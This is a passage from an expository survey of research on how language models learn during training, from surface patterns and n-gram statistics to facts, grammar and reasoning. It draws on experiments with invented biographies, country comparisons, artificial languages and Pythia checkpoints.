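The name of the middle phase can mislead, because the model could not have made a syntax error at any stage, even while babbling. Jin and Rinard let it choose only among program tokens, and since the language had no loops or conditions, any series of commands was a valid program. In the middle phase, the model learned the distribution of programs, meaning which commands tend to appear and in what combinations. The phases also overlap, since the share of correct programs had more than doubled before the last phase began.

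In the last quarter, the model's programs became no more varied, and its ability to predict the original programs improved only at the same rate as before, yet the share of correct programs more than tripled. The model's programs also became shorter, on average, than the originals, partly because it always took the most probable next token. Since the programs became more correct while growing less like the training data in length, better imitation of surface patterns is unlikely to fully explain the gain in correctness.

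Jin and Rinard also tested whether the network's internal numbers encoded the robot's situation. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from those numbers, after each command, which way the robot faced, how far it was from its starting point and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The probes' accuracy was lowest in the middle phase and rose through the last one, closely following the share of correct programs. By the end, the most capable probe scored 82.3% and the simplest 63.2%.

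Even if the network stored only a list of commands, a capable probe might calculate the robot's position from it. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant without changing the programs, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to read the resulting positions from the same internal numbers. If the network held only a list, the false meanings should have been as easy to read as the true ones. They were harder to read, with the most capable probe scoring 76.1% and the simplest 53.1%. The probes clearly did some of the calculation themselves, or they would have scored much lower with false meanings, but the network seems to have represented part of the robot's true situation.

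The network also could not simply have remembered the robot's situations after one to five commands, because every training program had at least six commands and the network had never seen a grid that resulted from fewer. The probes still read these situations about as well as those after six or more commands.

### Invented biographies

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied factual knowledge using biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. Every sentence gave the name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". No attribute could be worked out from the others, so a model had to know about Zhu to favour Shanghai over other cities. Each attribute had 25 sentence patterns. For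 each person, the researchers held back five of these patterns per attribute and tested the model on them, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

This design gives an exact loss for a model that has learned form but no facts, called the *no-knowledge baseline*. Such a model has learned which values are possible and how common they are, but nothing about any individual. With 800 equally likely birthplaces, it would give each a probability of 1/800, for a loss of ln 800 = 6.7. For the 100 degree subjects, the loss would be ln 100 = 4.6. The baseline is the average loss over the six attributes. A model at the baseline could write a biography in good English, with a real city after "is a native of" and a real subject after "holds a degree in", but the details would be right only by chance. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about individuals.

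The main model, with 44 million parameters, reached the baseline very quickly and stayed there for a long time before it began to learn about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. They considered whether the network was stuck near a saddle point, as in the theory of plateaus, or whether it needed several examples of the same person before it had evidence that Zhu's birthplace never changes. The near-proportional growth favours the second explanation, because doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a network that used a different mechanism in place of attention.

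Although the loss was flat during the plateau, the network was making progress that later learning depended on. To recall Zhu's birthplace, a transformer's attention has to carry information from the name to the point in the text where the city comes next. To test whether the model was learning to do this during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved its attention patterns at different times. They then restarted training from the original weights, using the saved patterns in place of the new model's own. The new model learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau at all.

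The exceptions were attention patterns saved very early in training, at steps 500 and 1,000, which were worse than those of an untrained network. At those steps, the model's attention went to the words that show the type of attribute, such as "is a native of", with little on the name. Those words are enough to predict that a city comes next. But focusing on them probably sends the corrections from each wrong prediction back to the wrong words, so the network is slow to learn that the name matters. An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so the name gets at least some weight. In this experiment, learning the general pattern first seems to have delayed the learning of facts.

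Real text mentions some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the i-th person appear with a frequency proportional to

i^(−α)

When α = 0, everyone appears equally often, and when α = 1, the most common person appears a thousand times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, probably because attention patterns learned from common people also work for rare ones. After the plateau, uneven data slowed learning because the people whose details the model had not yet learned rarely appeared.

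The researchers got the benefits of both by training first on a small group and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, this model recalled 94.9% of attributes. To check whether training on fewer people would do as well, they trained another model on only 83,000. It recalled 97.7% of those people's attributes, or 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000.

### Knowledge and confident error

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Nothing in that data shows where these people were born, so the model can do no better than the no-knowledge baseline. Its loss stayed at this baseline during the plateau. Shortly after the model began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the new people rose above the baseline, which means that it was giving high probabilities to particular wrong answers. For example, it might have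 gone from giving each city a probability of about 1/800 to giving one city a probability of one half (an invented figure).

So the model began making confident errors at almost the same time as it gained knowledge. It was less confident about people it hadn't seen than about those it had, and a program with access to its probabilities could use that difference to catch some of the errors, though someone who saw only the text could not. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) reports a related result for networks trained on artificial graphs, where false answers can appear while the training loss is still falling.

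More training improved the model's recall of the people in the data but did not teach it facts about anyone else. When the researchers then trained it on biographies of new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in reduced the loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

Some of that loss may be temporary. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a transformer about two groups of invented people, then continued training on new people whose facts overlapped with those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those people, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the model's representations of all the old facts in the same direction.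 When they subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared, so the facts had still been there. A checkpoint that fails a factual test may therefore still have the fact stored.

The shift was quick because every new example pushed the model in the same direction, while each new fact had to be learned from its own examples. For the same reason, the model learned what biographies look like before it learned about the individuals in them.

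### Which country is larger?

In the biographies, a wrong city does not show what the model used instead of knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions on which surface cues and facts can disagree. One question is whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text mentions France about three times as often. A model will answer "France" if it picks the more familiar name or if it always picks the first name it reads.

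The researchers asked about each pair in both orders. At every checkpoint, they then fitted a formula to predict the model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first country = w₀ + w₁·log(mentions₁/mentions₂) + w₂·log(area₁/area₂)

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second country in the question. The constant w₀ measures a preference for the first or second position, w₁ measures reliance on frequency, and w₂ measures reliance on the true areas. The researchers tested how much each one mattered by removing it and recording how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

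Models with 163 million parameters could not learn the task from a billion tokens of ordinary text, so Chan and colleagues replaced a small share of the text with correct comparisons, such as a sentence naming the larger of two countries. The size of that share determined which phases appeared.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model mainly relied on, in order |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end |
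| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then true area |
| 1% | Frequency, then true area |

The frequency phase was almost the same in every case, peaking around step 200 and fading by step 1,000 of about 7,500. Reliance on true area began around step 2,500 with 0.1% comparison sentences and within the first 1,000 steps with 1%. The models also relied on true area for pairs of countries that the researchers had left out of the comparison sentences, so they had not just memorised the answers.

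Chan and colleagues tested what caused the frequency phase by selecting text that mentioned every country about equally often. This made the phase much weaker, and balancing the comparison sentences too nearly eliminated it. The fully balanced models also learned to use the true areas earliest. The early preference for familiar names therefore came largely from the uneven data, and balancing the data mostly removed it without any change to the network.

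This looks inconsistent with the biographies, where uneven data shortened the plateau. (Chan and colleagues cite that result backwards, as a benefit of balanced data.) The difference is probably due to what frequency can predict. How often a person appears in the invented biographies gives no clue to their birthplace, so people who appear often just give the model more practice. Larger countries tend to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and mentions. A model can therefore guess size fairly well from frequency, which lowers its loss before it knows any areas.

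The position phase is harder to explain. Since the test presents every pair in both orders, always choosing the first country scores exactly 50%, which is worse than choosing the more familiar one. A model can therefore get worse at the task as it moves from one surface cue to another. Chan and colleagues suggest that in each phase the model uses the cue that is easiest to learn at the time, but they have not identified the mechanism.

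Even in the models that learned to use area, frequency still affected the answers, though it had mostly lost its early lead as the main strategy. Until the end of training, these models were right more often when the larger country was also the more frequent one.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, describe their models as learning the most abstract, global patterns first and local ones later. N-gram theories put single words before pairs and longer sequences, so one might expect the opposite order, with a network starting from particular word combinations and working up to general categories.

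Their artificial language had four categories of 40 words each, M, N, P and Q, which always appeared in that order. The researchers split N, P and Q into halves, then split the halves of P and Q into groups of ten. A word from a P group of ten could be followed only by a word from the matching Q group. English has similar layers. After "She drank the", one can expect a noun, more specifically a noun for a thing, and more specifically still a noun for a liquid. Each string also had an unrelated word at its beginning or end, so that the model could not rely on fixed positions.

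The researchers followed one model for 150,000 training steps. It separated the broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the smallest groups by step 134,000. On average, a hundred models with different random starts learned these distinctions in the same order, and the order held when the researchers rearranged M, N and P. At step 15,000, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word but mixed the Q groups together. It gave some combinations that never occurred in training a higher probability than some that did.

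"Local" here means narrow, not nearby. In the original word order, the word that determines the Q group comes immediately before it, so pairs of neighbouring words contain every level of the pattern. A bigram model that had counted enough pairs would learn all the levels at once. The result therefore does not contradict the prediction that short-range patterns come first, but it shows that patterns at the same distance can be learned at very different times.

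The size of each pattern may explain the order. The language has 170 words, and a model that knows progressively more about the last category could reduce its loss as follows:

| What the model knows about the next word | Possible words | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 170 | 5.1 |
| It belongs to Q | 40 | 3.7 |
| It belongs to the right half of Q | 20 | 3.0 |
| It belongs to the right group of ten | 10 | 2.3 |

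The first distinction reduces the loss by 1.4 and each of the others by 0.7. The halves also help to predict P from N, while the smallest groups help only with Q. The broader distinctions therefore reduce the overall loss more, and a network that learns stronger patterns first, as the linear theory predicts, would learn them first. A simple pattern in this sense makes few distinctions and applies to many examples, and it may span any distance.

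The biographies fit the same description. The model first learned that a city follows "is a native of", which is true for everyone, and only later learned which city went with which person. In this case, the broad pattern was one of presentation and the narrow one was one of substance. This is common in ordinary text, but it need not be so. Wang and colleagues' language contains no facts, so their result concerns only the order in which models learn surface patterns.

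Wang and colleagues go further and say they are certain that real language models cannot begin by learning how fragments combine into words and learn grammar afterwards. Their data cannot show this, because they generated every permitted combination of core words equally often, so the language had no stock phrases to learn early. In English, a few combinations such as "of the" are extremely common, and a network might learn them before the general category of nouns. The models were also tiny, with one layer and only four numbers to represent each word, which may have made them unusually slow to learn fine distinctions.

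A follow-up study, *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested a pattern that pairs of words could not reveal. Its strings contained seven words, two of them hidden for the model to fill in. Some strings included the sequence B-A-A with a word from category M, while others had A-B-A with a word from category N. Both sequences contain two A words and one B word, so the model could not distinguish M from N by counting which words occur together and had to recognise the sequence as a whole. Additional strings removed another possible clue by ensuring that M and N words appeared together as often as chance would predict.

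The main model separated A from B by step 4,000 but did not separate M from N until step 39,200. In a control language where both M and N accompanied A-B-A, a model still had not separated them after 1.5 million steps, so the main model must have used the sequences to tell M from N. On average across a hundred models, the two kinds of learning overlapped more than these step counts suggest. Models began to learn which words accompanied each sequence as soon as they detected the sequences, though they usually mastered the sequences first.

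Here the short-range pattern did come first, because the longer-range one depended on it. The two studies suggest that networks learn broad categories before narrow ones and parts before wholes. Either order could lead a model to learn presentation before substance. For example, a model needs to recognise "the capital of" as a phrase before it can connect the phrase with a country, and it can learn that a place name comes next long before it learns which one.

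### From artificial data to real text

Artificial data let researchers establish causes. When Zucchet and colleagues doubled the number of people, the plateau roughly doubled, and when Chan and colleagues balanced the mentions of countries, the frequency phase faded. But the timings depend on the researchers' choices. Going from 4,000 to 256,000 people makes the plateau roughly 60 times as long. Jin and Rinard's model spent half its training writing mostly wrong programs, but that doesn't show when a chatbot's model learns to program.

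Facts in real text also range from common to rare, so their separate plateaus could average out to a smooth curve, as the subtasks did in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. Zucchet and colleagues still expect plateaus on individual tasks in real training whenever the model must first develop a new mechanism.

Chan and colleagues checked their result on the OLMo 2 models, whose training text had no added comparison sentences. They tested nine kinds of comparison, including people's birth years and universities' endowments, each in two versions, one asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. After 9 billion tokens, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, relied mainly on frequency in 15 of the 18 versions. Eight of those 15 asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. The model's later phases mostly followed the same order as in the small models,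 but it skipped some and did not learn every comparison.

The timing varied greatly with model size. For country areas, the 32-billion-parameter model began to use the true values after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never did, although each saw about 4 trillion tokens. At this scale the researchers could not change the data and retrain, so they could not confirm that uneven mentions caused the frequency phase. Even in the small models, balancing the mentions also changed the topics of the text, for example by removing articles about American politics and adding some about fruit in Madagascar.

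Accuracy alone would have been misleading for the smallest OLMo 2 model. It compared country areas correctly 67% of the time after 5 billion tokens, 44% after 693 billion and 61% at the end. The early score probably reflected how much more often large countries are mentioned, more than any knowledge of their areas.

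## Word predictions during training: from word frequency to longer sequences

Researchers can compare a network's predictions on ordinary text with those of simple n-gram models, though ordinary text has no exact no-knowledge baseline like the one for the invented biographies. They count the n-grams in the network's training text, calculate what a unigram, bigram or longer n-gram model would predict at any point in a sentence, and see which of these models the network most resembles at each checkpoint.

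### Three ways to compare a network with an n-gram model

In the most common comparison, researchers take real sentences and record the log probability that the network and the n-gram model each gave to the word that actually comes next. They then calculate the correlation between the two sets of log probabilities across thousands of words.

A second comparison covers the whole vocabulary, including all the words that could have come next but didn't. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

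D = Σ q(w)·ln(q(w)/p(w))

Here q(w) is the n-gram model's probability for word w, p(w) is the network's, and the sum runs over every word. D is 0 when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a language has only two words, one of which makes up 90% of all text. A network that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37 from the unigram model. Once it gives the common word 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04.

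The third method measures the network's loss on text generated by an n-gram model, with each word drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. On bigram text, a network gets the lowest possible average loss if it predicts exactly like the bigram model. Its loss is higher if its predictions assume that sentences make sense, because the generated sentences don't.

A high correlation between a network's predictions and an n-gram model's on real text means little by itself. N-gram models predict real text fairly well, so any network that learns to predict it will resemble them to some degree. A resemblance that rises and then falls while the network's loss on real text keeps improving is more informative, because the network must have been closer to the n-gram model than good prediction requires.

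### From single words to phrases

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) studied two transformers and two LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The networks had 37 to 109 million parameters. Each network's predictions first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. They kept approaching the bigram distribution for a while longer before moving away from that too. The transformers had no built-in reason to favour neighbouring words, since the numbers that encoded word position started out random. The order therefore probably comes more from the task of predicting text than from the design of the network.

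Some predictions got worse during the unigram stage. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary, so every word here started with a loss of about 10.3. As one of the LSTMs learned word frequencies, its loss on "for" fell, but its loss on "lollipop" rose above the starting value because "lollipop" is rarer than the average token. This is consistent with a network learning the constant answer first, as Rubruck and colleagues described.

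Frequency also accounted for 91 to 94% of the variation in when the networks learned about 600 words from a standard list of children's early vocabulary. It accounted for only 1% of the variation in when children learned them. The networks' first words included "the", "of" and "with", and "giraffe" and "zebra" were among their last. Children start with words like "daddy", "ball" and "woof".

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, followed 67 sets of minimal pairs, each testing one grammatical pattern. Networks with different designs, starting weights and training texts learned the patterns in much the same order. Early in training, their successes and failures resembled those of a unigram model, which scored 100% on seven of the sets and 0% on eight others. In one set, the right sentence always has an ordinary pronoun such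 as "she" where the wrong one has "herself", so the unigram model, which prefers the more common word, is always right. Some of the networks' scores on sets like this started high and later dropped. A network that picks the right sentence early in training may therefore be relying on word frequency rather than grammar.

The text that networks produce shows the early stages of training most clearly. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*) trained a 124-million-parameter transformer five times and had it complete sentences at many checkpoints.

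| Step | Tokens seen | Typical continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Random tokens, such as "gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | Almost nothing but "the", commas and full stops |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life" |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | "a very important part of the process of getting your business off the ground" |
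| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | An offer of a home "in the desirable area of North Vancouver" |

At step 100, "the", commas and full stops made up 99.8% of the output. At step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained "of the first", most of them at least twice. By step 10,000 the sentences were generally coherent, though about one in nine completions still repeated a three-word phrase three times or more.

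The sampling method made the early networks look more repetitive than they were. It sharpened the probabilities before each draw, so that a token twice as likely as another became ten times as likely. Even a perfect unigram model sampled this way would output little except its few most common tokens. The stages also overlapped. The networks' probabilities most closely resembled a unigram model's around step 1,000, when their output already consisted of short phrases. Their resemblance to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

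Chang and colleagues also followed the loss on a million individual tokens. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a single token often dropped or jumped suddenly. These changes came at similar times in all five runs, even though each run had different starting weights and saw the text in a different order, so chance was not their main cause. Tokens that a 5-gram model predicts well were the least likely to have their loss rise again after falling. Chang and colleagues describe training as early n-gram learning followed by slow improvement on the words that n-grams predict poorly. These words probably include many that depend on a fact about a particular person or place.

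### The same order in 1,418 model instances

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the widest test of this pattern. It covers 1,418 model instances, counting every checkpoint of every training run separately. The models had from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on one of two bodies of text. Besides transformers, they included two newer kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using every earlier token directly. To compare the three kinds fairly, the researchers trained 18 small models, six of each, on the same text in the same order.

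The test words came from web sentences that did not appear in either training text. For each word, Michaelov and colleagues calculated n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5, using counts from the model's own training text. Even a huge text lacks many long sequences, so they used backoff. If a five-word sequence never occurred, they took the probability based on one less word of context and multiplied it by 0.4, repeating this down to single words if necessary.

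In every model, the correlation with unigram probabilities peaked first, then those with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram probabilities, in that order. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. Starting weights made almost no difference to this pattern, and the type of network made little difference. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities of the 18 purpose-built models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, even between a transformer and a Mamba model.

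Model size mattered more. The predictions of small and large models ended up about equally correlated with 5-grams, but those of large models moved much further away from the frequencies of single words and word pairs. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to replace these simple predictions with better ones.

The amount of text seen does not explain when the stages occurred. Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per step, four times as many as the models trained on the other text, yet they generally needed more steps to reach each stage. Under theories such as Cagnetta and Wyart's, which concern how much text is needed to detect a pattern, Pythia models would need fewer steps if text were the limiting factor. Estimating word frequencies takes very little text, so the limit at this stage is more likely the speed at which gradient descent can change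 the weights.

### What "98% of the variance" means

The n-gram probabilities are related to one another, since a word that is common overall is also common after most other words. To separate their effects, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a formula at each checkpoint:

log p(network) = b₀ + b₁·log p(unigram) + b₂·log p(5-gram) + b₃·similarity

The last term measures how similar a word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ changed in three phases:

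| Phase | Word frequency (b₁) | 5-gram probability (b₂) | Similarity (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to its peak | Slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Dips briefly in some analyses |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |

These three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the networks' log-probabilities. This does not show that language models are almost entirely n-gram models.

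First, the formula fitted best at a single moment in training, when the influence of word frequency peaked. At that point it explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then became much worse, especially in the largest models, though the formula still explained at least 50% of the variance for the rest of training.

The unexplained part can also be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a network's log-probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 3. The formula would typically miss the network's probability by a factor of about 1.5 if it explained 98% of the variance, and by a factor of about 8 if it explained 50%.

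Even an ideal predictor would score well above zero on this measure, because common words are more likely than rare ones in most contexts. The formula shows how well frequency and short sequences can approximate a network's probabilities, but even a close match would not show that the network calculates them that way.

The choice of test sentences probably raises the figure too. Michaelov and colleagues excluded every sentence with a capital letter anywhere except in its first word. This rule excludes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and most other statements about particular people and places. Knowledge of such facts could therefore improve greatly with almost no effect on the formula's fit. In the last phase, the fit dropped more for the largest Pythia models than for the smaller ones, while the largest models began to do better on standard benchmarks. The formula may therefore leave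 out most of what makes a model useful.

The 5-gram term also reflects some substance, since a 5-gram model can get a frequent fact right by lookup. As training moves from single-word frequencies to five-word sequences, the network therefore learns longer patterns, some of which contain facts.

### Related words in the first hundred steps

The similarity term is a problem for the idea that networks learn surface patterns before meaning. Michaelov and colleagues calculated it with fastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar settings. They compared the test word's list with the average of the lists for the words before it. After a sentence about boats and tides, "harbour" would score higher than "carburettor". The networks' probabilities began to correlate with this measure within the first 10 to 100 steps, at about the same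 time as with word frequency and before longer n-grams had much influence.

Part of this early correlation is an effect of word frequency. FastText represents rare words less accurately, so they tend to look less similar to their surroundings. Similarity correlated with the logarithm of word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69 in one version of the fastText data and at 0.34 to 0.35 in another. The formula controls for frequency, and similarity still had a separate effect from the first phase on. But the formula removes only the linear part of the relationship, so some of the remaining effect in the very first steps may still be due to frequency.

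Another experiment makes it more plausible that networks are sensitive to topic early in training. Choshen and colleagues built a restricted transformer that received the preceding words without their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" were identical inputs. Early in training, an ordinary network's pattern of scores on the grammar tests was closer to this restricted model's than to that of any n-gram model longer than a single word. Later, the n-gram models, which use word order, matched it better. So the network seems to have learned which words go together before it learned much about their order.

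That is a weak kind of meaning, the sort of association that links "Australia" to "Sydney" as readily as to "Canberra", and it is not yet substance. Still, models appear to start learning roughly what a text is about alongside word frequency, before they learn much of grammar, so the order "frequency, then grammar, then meaning" is too simple.

### Random text: better, worse, then better again

Belrose and colleagues, who proved that n-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of moments, applied the third method of comparison to the Pythia models. They sampled 4,096 sequences from a unigram model and 4,096 from a bigram model, each about 2,000 tokens long, and measured every Pythia model's loss on them at successive checkpoints.

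On both kinds of text, the loss fell steeply and reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, slightly earlier for unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000. Up to that step, the results match those for images, where networks relied on averages and pairwise correlations for a while and then stopped. Once a network starts to use longer sequences, it predicts sensible continuations of phrases such as "of the", and its loss rises because random text often continues differently. On 3-gram text, the loss levelled off at this point without rising.

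But then the loss on unigram and bigram text fell again, which had not happened with images. Belrose and colleagues think the networks had learned to adapt to the text they were given. After a thousand tokens of random text, a network can work out what the next tokens will be like. If so, loss should be lower near the end of a sequence than near the beginning. In the largest Pythia model, loss was the same at every position at the earliest checkpoints, but at later ones it fell over the sequence. For bigram text, this began only after step 8,000. This evidence fits the explanation, but it is correlational and comes from six checkpoints of one model.

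Small transformers show how such an ability can develop. Models with two layers and about three million parameters first learn bigrams, then longer n-grams and the use of word position. Over two further stages, they form an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "green lollipop" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "lollipop" after the next "green". This would help a great deal in random bigram text, where the same pairs recur. Many of these stages are not visible in the overall loss.

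A low loss on bigram text has different causes early and late in training. At step 200, a Pythia model does well on it because it predicts nearly all text from bigram frequencies. At the end of training, it does well because it can recognise unusual text and adjust its predictions. In Michaelov and colleagues' results, larger models move further from unigram and bigram predictions on ordinary sentences. In Belrose's, larger models are better at predicting random unigram and bigram text late in training, while the smallest ones get worse at it again. These results are compatible because a large model can adjust its predictions to each kind of text.

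### N-gram knowledge inside the network

All these comparisons use only a network's outputs, so they do not show how the network produces them. A network may stop predicting like a bigram model but still use what it learned about pairs of words.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) found small sets of parameters in trained networks that could make bigram predictions alone, with nearly all the other parameters set to zero. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters they considered were enough. This subnetwork's predictions had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the whole network.

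Chang and Bergen repeated the search at earlier checkpoints. The subnetwork's resemblance to a bigram model peaked around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole network's did. So the network kept getting better at bigrams even as its outputs became less like a bigram model's. After that, the subnetwork needed more parameters to reach the same accuracy, perhaps because the network had begun to reuse some parameters for more complex predictions.

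The network keeps its early bigram knowledge, and later predictions seem to build on it. When the bigram subnetwork was removed from a finished model, the model could only repeat a single common token, whereas removing an equally large random set of parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence than finding the subnetwork, because a search through hundreds of millions of parameters could find a set that does almost anything. The method also found bigram subnetworks in untrained models, though they were less accurate.

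In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found that the outputs of two Pythia models were closest to the unigram distribution, which reflects only how common each token is, at training steps 128 and 256 and then moved away from it. But a simple probe could still recover each token's frequency from the models' internal representations about as well as before.

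Information can also be present inside a network before it affects the outputs. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The probe improved fastest around step 300, while the model's score on minimal pairs testing this agreement improved fastest around step 1,400. A network whose outputs still look like those of a simple n-gram model may therefore already contain some grammatical information. But the gap between the two may be smaller than it looks, because the last word before the verb is enough to guess singular or plural correctly 85% of the time, and the probe did not beat that figure until about step 1,000.

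A network can also resemble a 5-gram model in average probability without being equivalent to one. Choshen and colleagues compared networks with a 5-gram model trained on the same text. Two networks with the same average score on grammar tests usually did well and poorly on the same patterns, but a network and a 5-gram model with the same average score often differed in which patterns they handled well.

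Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed example of a mechanism that changes while the outputs stay steady, in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They studied a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, in which one neuron (a single unit of the network) becomes active when the text is in German. Neurons in later layers recognise the beginnings of common German three-token sequences and predict how they end. In the finished model, these later neurons work only if the German neuron is active.

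The two parts formed at about the same time, around the tenth checkpoint, when the model was rapidly improving on text in general. But they were not yet connected. Quirke and colleagues tested the connection by fixing the German neuron at its average value for English text, so that it could no longer signal German.

| Checkpoint | Increase in loss on German text without the neuron's signal |
|---|---|
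| 20 | 0.4% |
| 100 | Over 10% |

Holding the neuron fixed had a negligible effect on the loss for the selected three-token sequences before the thirtieth checkpoint, but more than doubled it by the end of training. Yet with the neuron working normally, the model's predictions of these sequences had hardly improved since the early jump. Comparing the model's outputs with those of a 3-gram model would have shown almost no change over this period, although the model's predictions of German sequences were gradually coming to depend on whether the text was German.

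The researchers chose these sequences because the neuron mattered for them, so most n-grams may not work this way. They are unsure why the connection formed, since it did not improve the predictions. They suspect it keeps similar strings of letters in other languages from triggering German sequences.

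## Test scores during training: grammar, facts and reasoning

Comparing a network with n-gram models shows which patterns its predictions resemble, but not whether its answers are right. To measure correctness during training, researchers need test scores from successive checkpoints. Grammar scores generally level off while knowledge scores are still rising, partly because grammar tests are often easier to pass. Few researchers have measured when models learn style.

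### Two early studies

In *Probing Across Time* (2021), Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained RoBERTa, a transformer with 125 million parameters that learns by filling in missing words, and tested about 62 checkpoints saved during training. For grammar, they used minimal pairs and simple classifiers that predicted each word's grammatical role from the network's activations. For facts and common sense, the model filled in missing words, such as "shampoo" in a sentence about bathing a dog. For reasoning, it chose a word from a short list, such as "never", "rarely" or "always" in a sentence about whether chickens have horns.

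The classifiers reached 97% of their best score within the first 20% of training, and the model did so on most minimal-pair tests too. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of training to get that far, and its scores fluctuated more. On many of the reasoning tests it showed no steady improvement, and on the set that included the chickens, it scored best before training began. This order largely held when the researchers trained on other kinds and amounts of text. RoBERTa is very small by current standards, so its failure at reasoning is weak evidence about today's models.

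In a pilot run, the loss began to level off after only 50,000 of the million steps. The model therefore learned many of its facts while the loss was falling very slowly, as Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts.

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of text instead. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, they compared twelve versions of RoBERTa, trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, with the original, trained on about 30 billion.

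| What the test required | When scores improved most |
|---|---|
| Agreement, as in "these casseroles disgust Kayla" | 1 to 10 million words |
| Links between distant words, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" | 1 to 100 million words |
| Common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | 1 to 30 billion words |
| Language understanding (five tasks, after extra training on each) | Mostly above 1 billion words, and still rising at 30 billion |

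Across all minimal pairs, models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 percentage points of people, and 300 times more text added only 6 points. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues suggest that models learn agreement first because the words involved are usually close together and nearly every sentence contains an example. These match the two explanations from theory, short range and high frequency, but the test cannot separate them. Even the original RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words, did poorly on pairs such as "Nobody ate more than two cookies" and "Nobody ate at least two cookies", where only the first is acceptable.

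Grammar scores are also noisy. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, gave the same twelve models a different set of grammar tests. Two models trained on 100 million words differed by 15 points, and the better one outscored every model trained on a billion. In three of the six groups of tests, models trained on less text did as well as or better than those trained on more. A single score is therefore a poor guide to when a model learned a particular pattern. But this noise is unlikely to explain why common sense took billions of words to learn.

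### Grammar levels off within a few billion tokens

Later studies used models that predict the next token, as chatbots do. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tested Pythia models at 34 checkpoints during training on about 300 billion tokens. They measured formal competence with two collections of grammar tests, and functional competence with six sets of questions on school science, everyday physics, social situations and common sense. They adjusted every score so that random guessing would score zero.

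The formal scores levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, just over 1% of the training run, while the functional scores kept rising. These scores are averages across five models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Smaller models were excluded because they did no better than chance on many of the functional tests. The study was mainly about the human brain, and it found that a model's similarity to activity in the brain's language areas followed its formal scores more closely than its functional ones.

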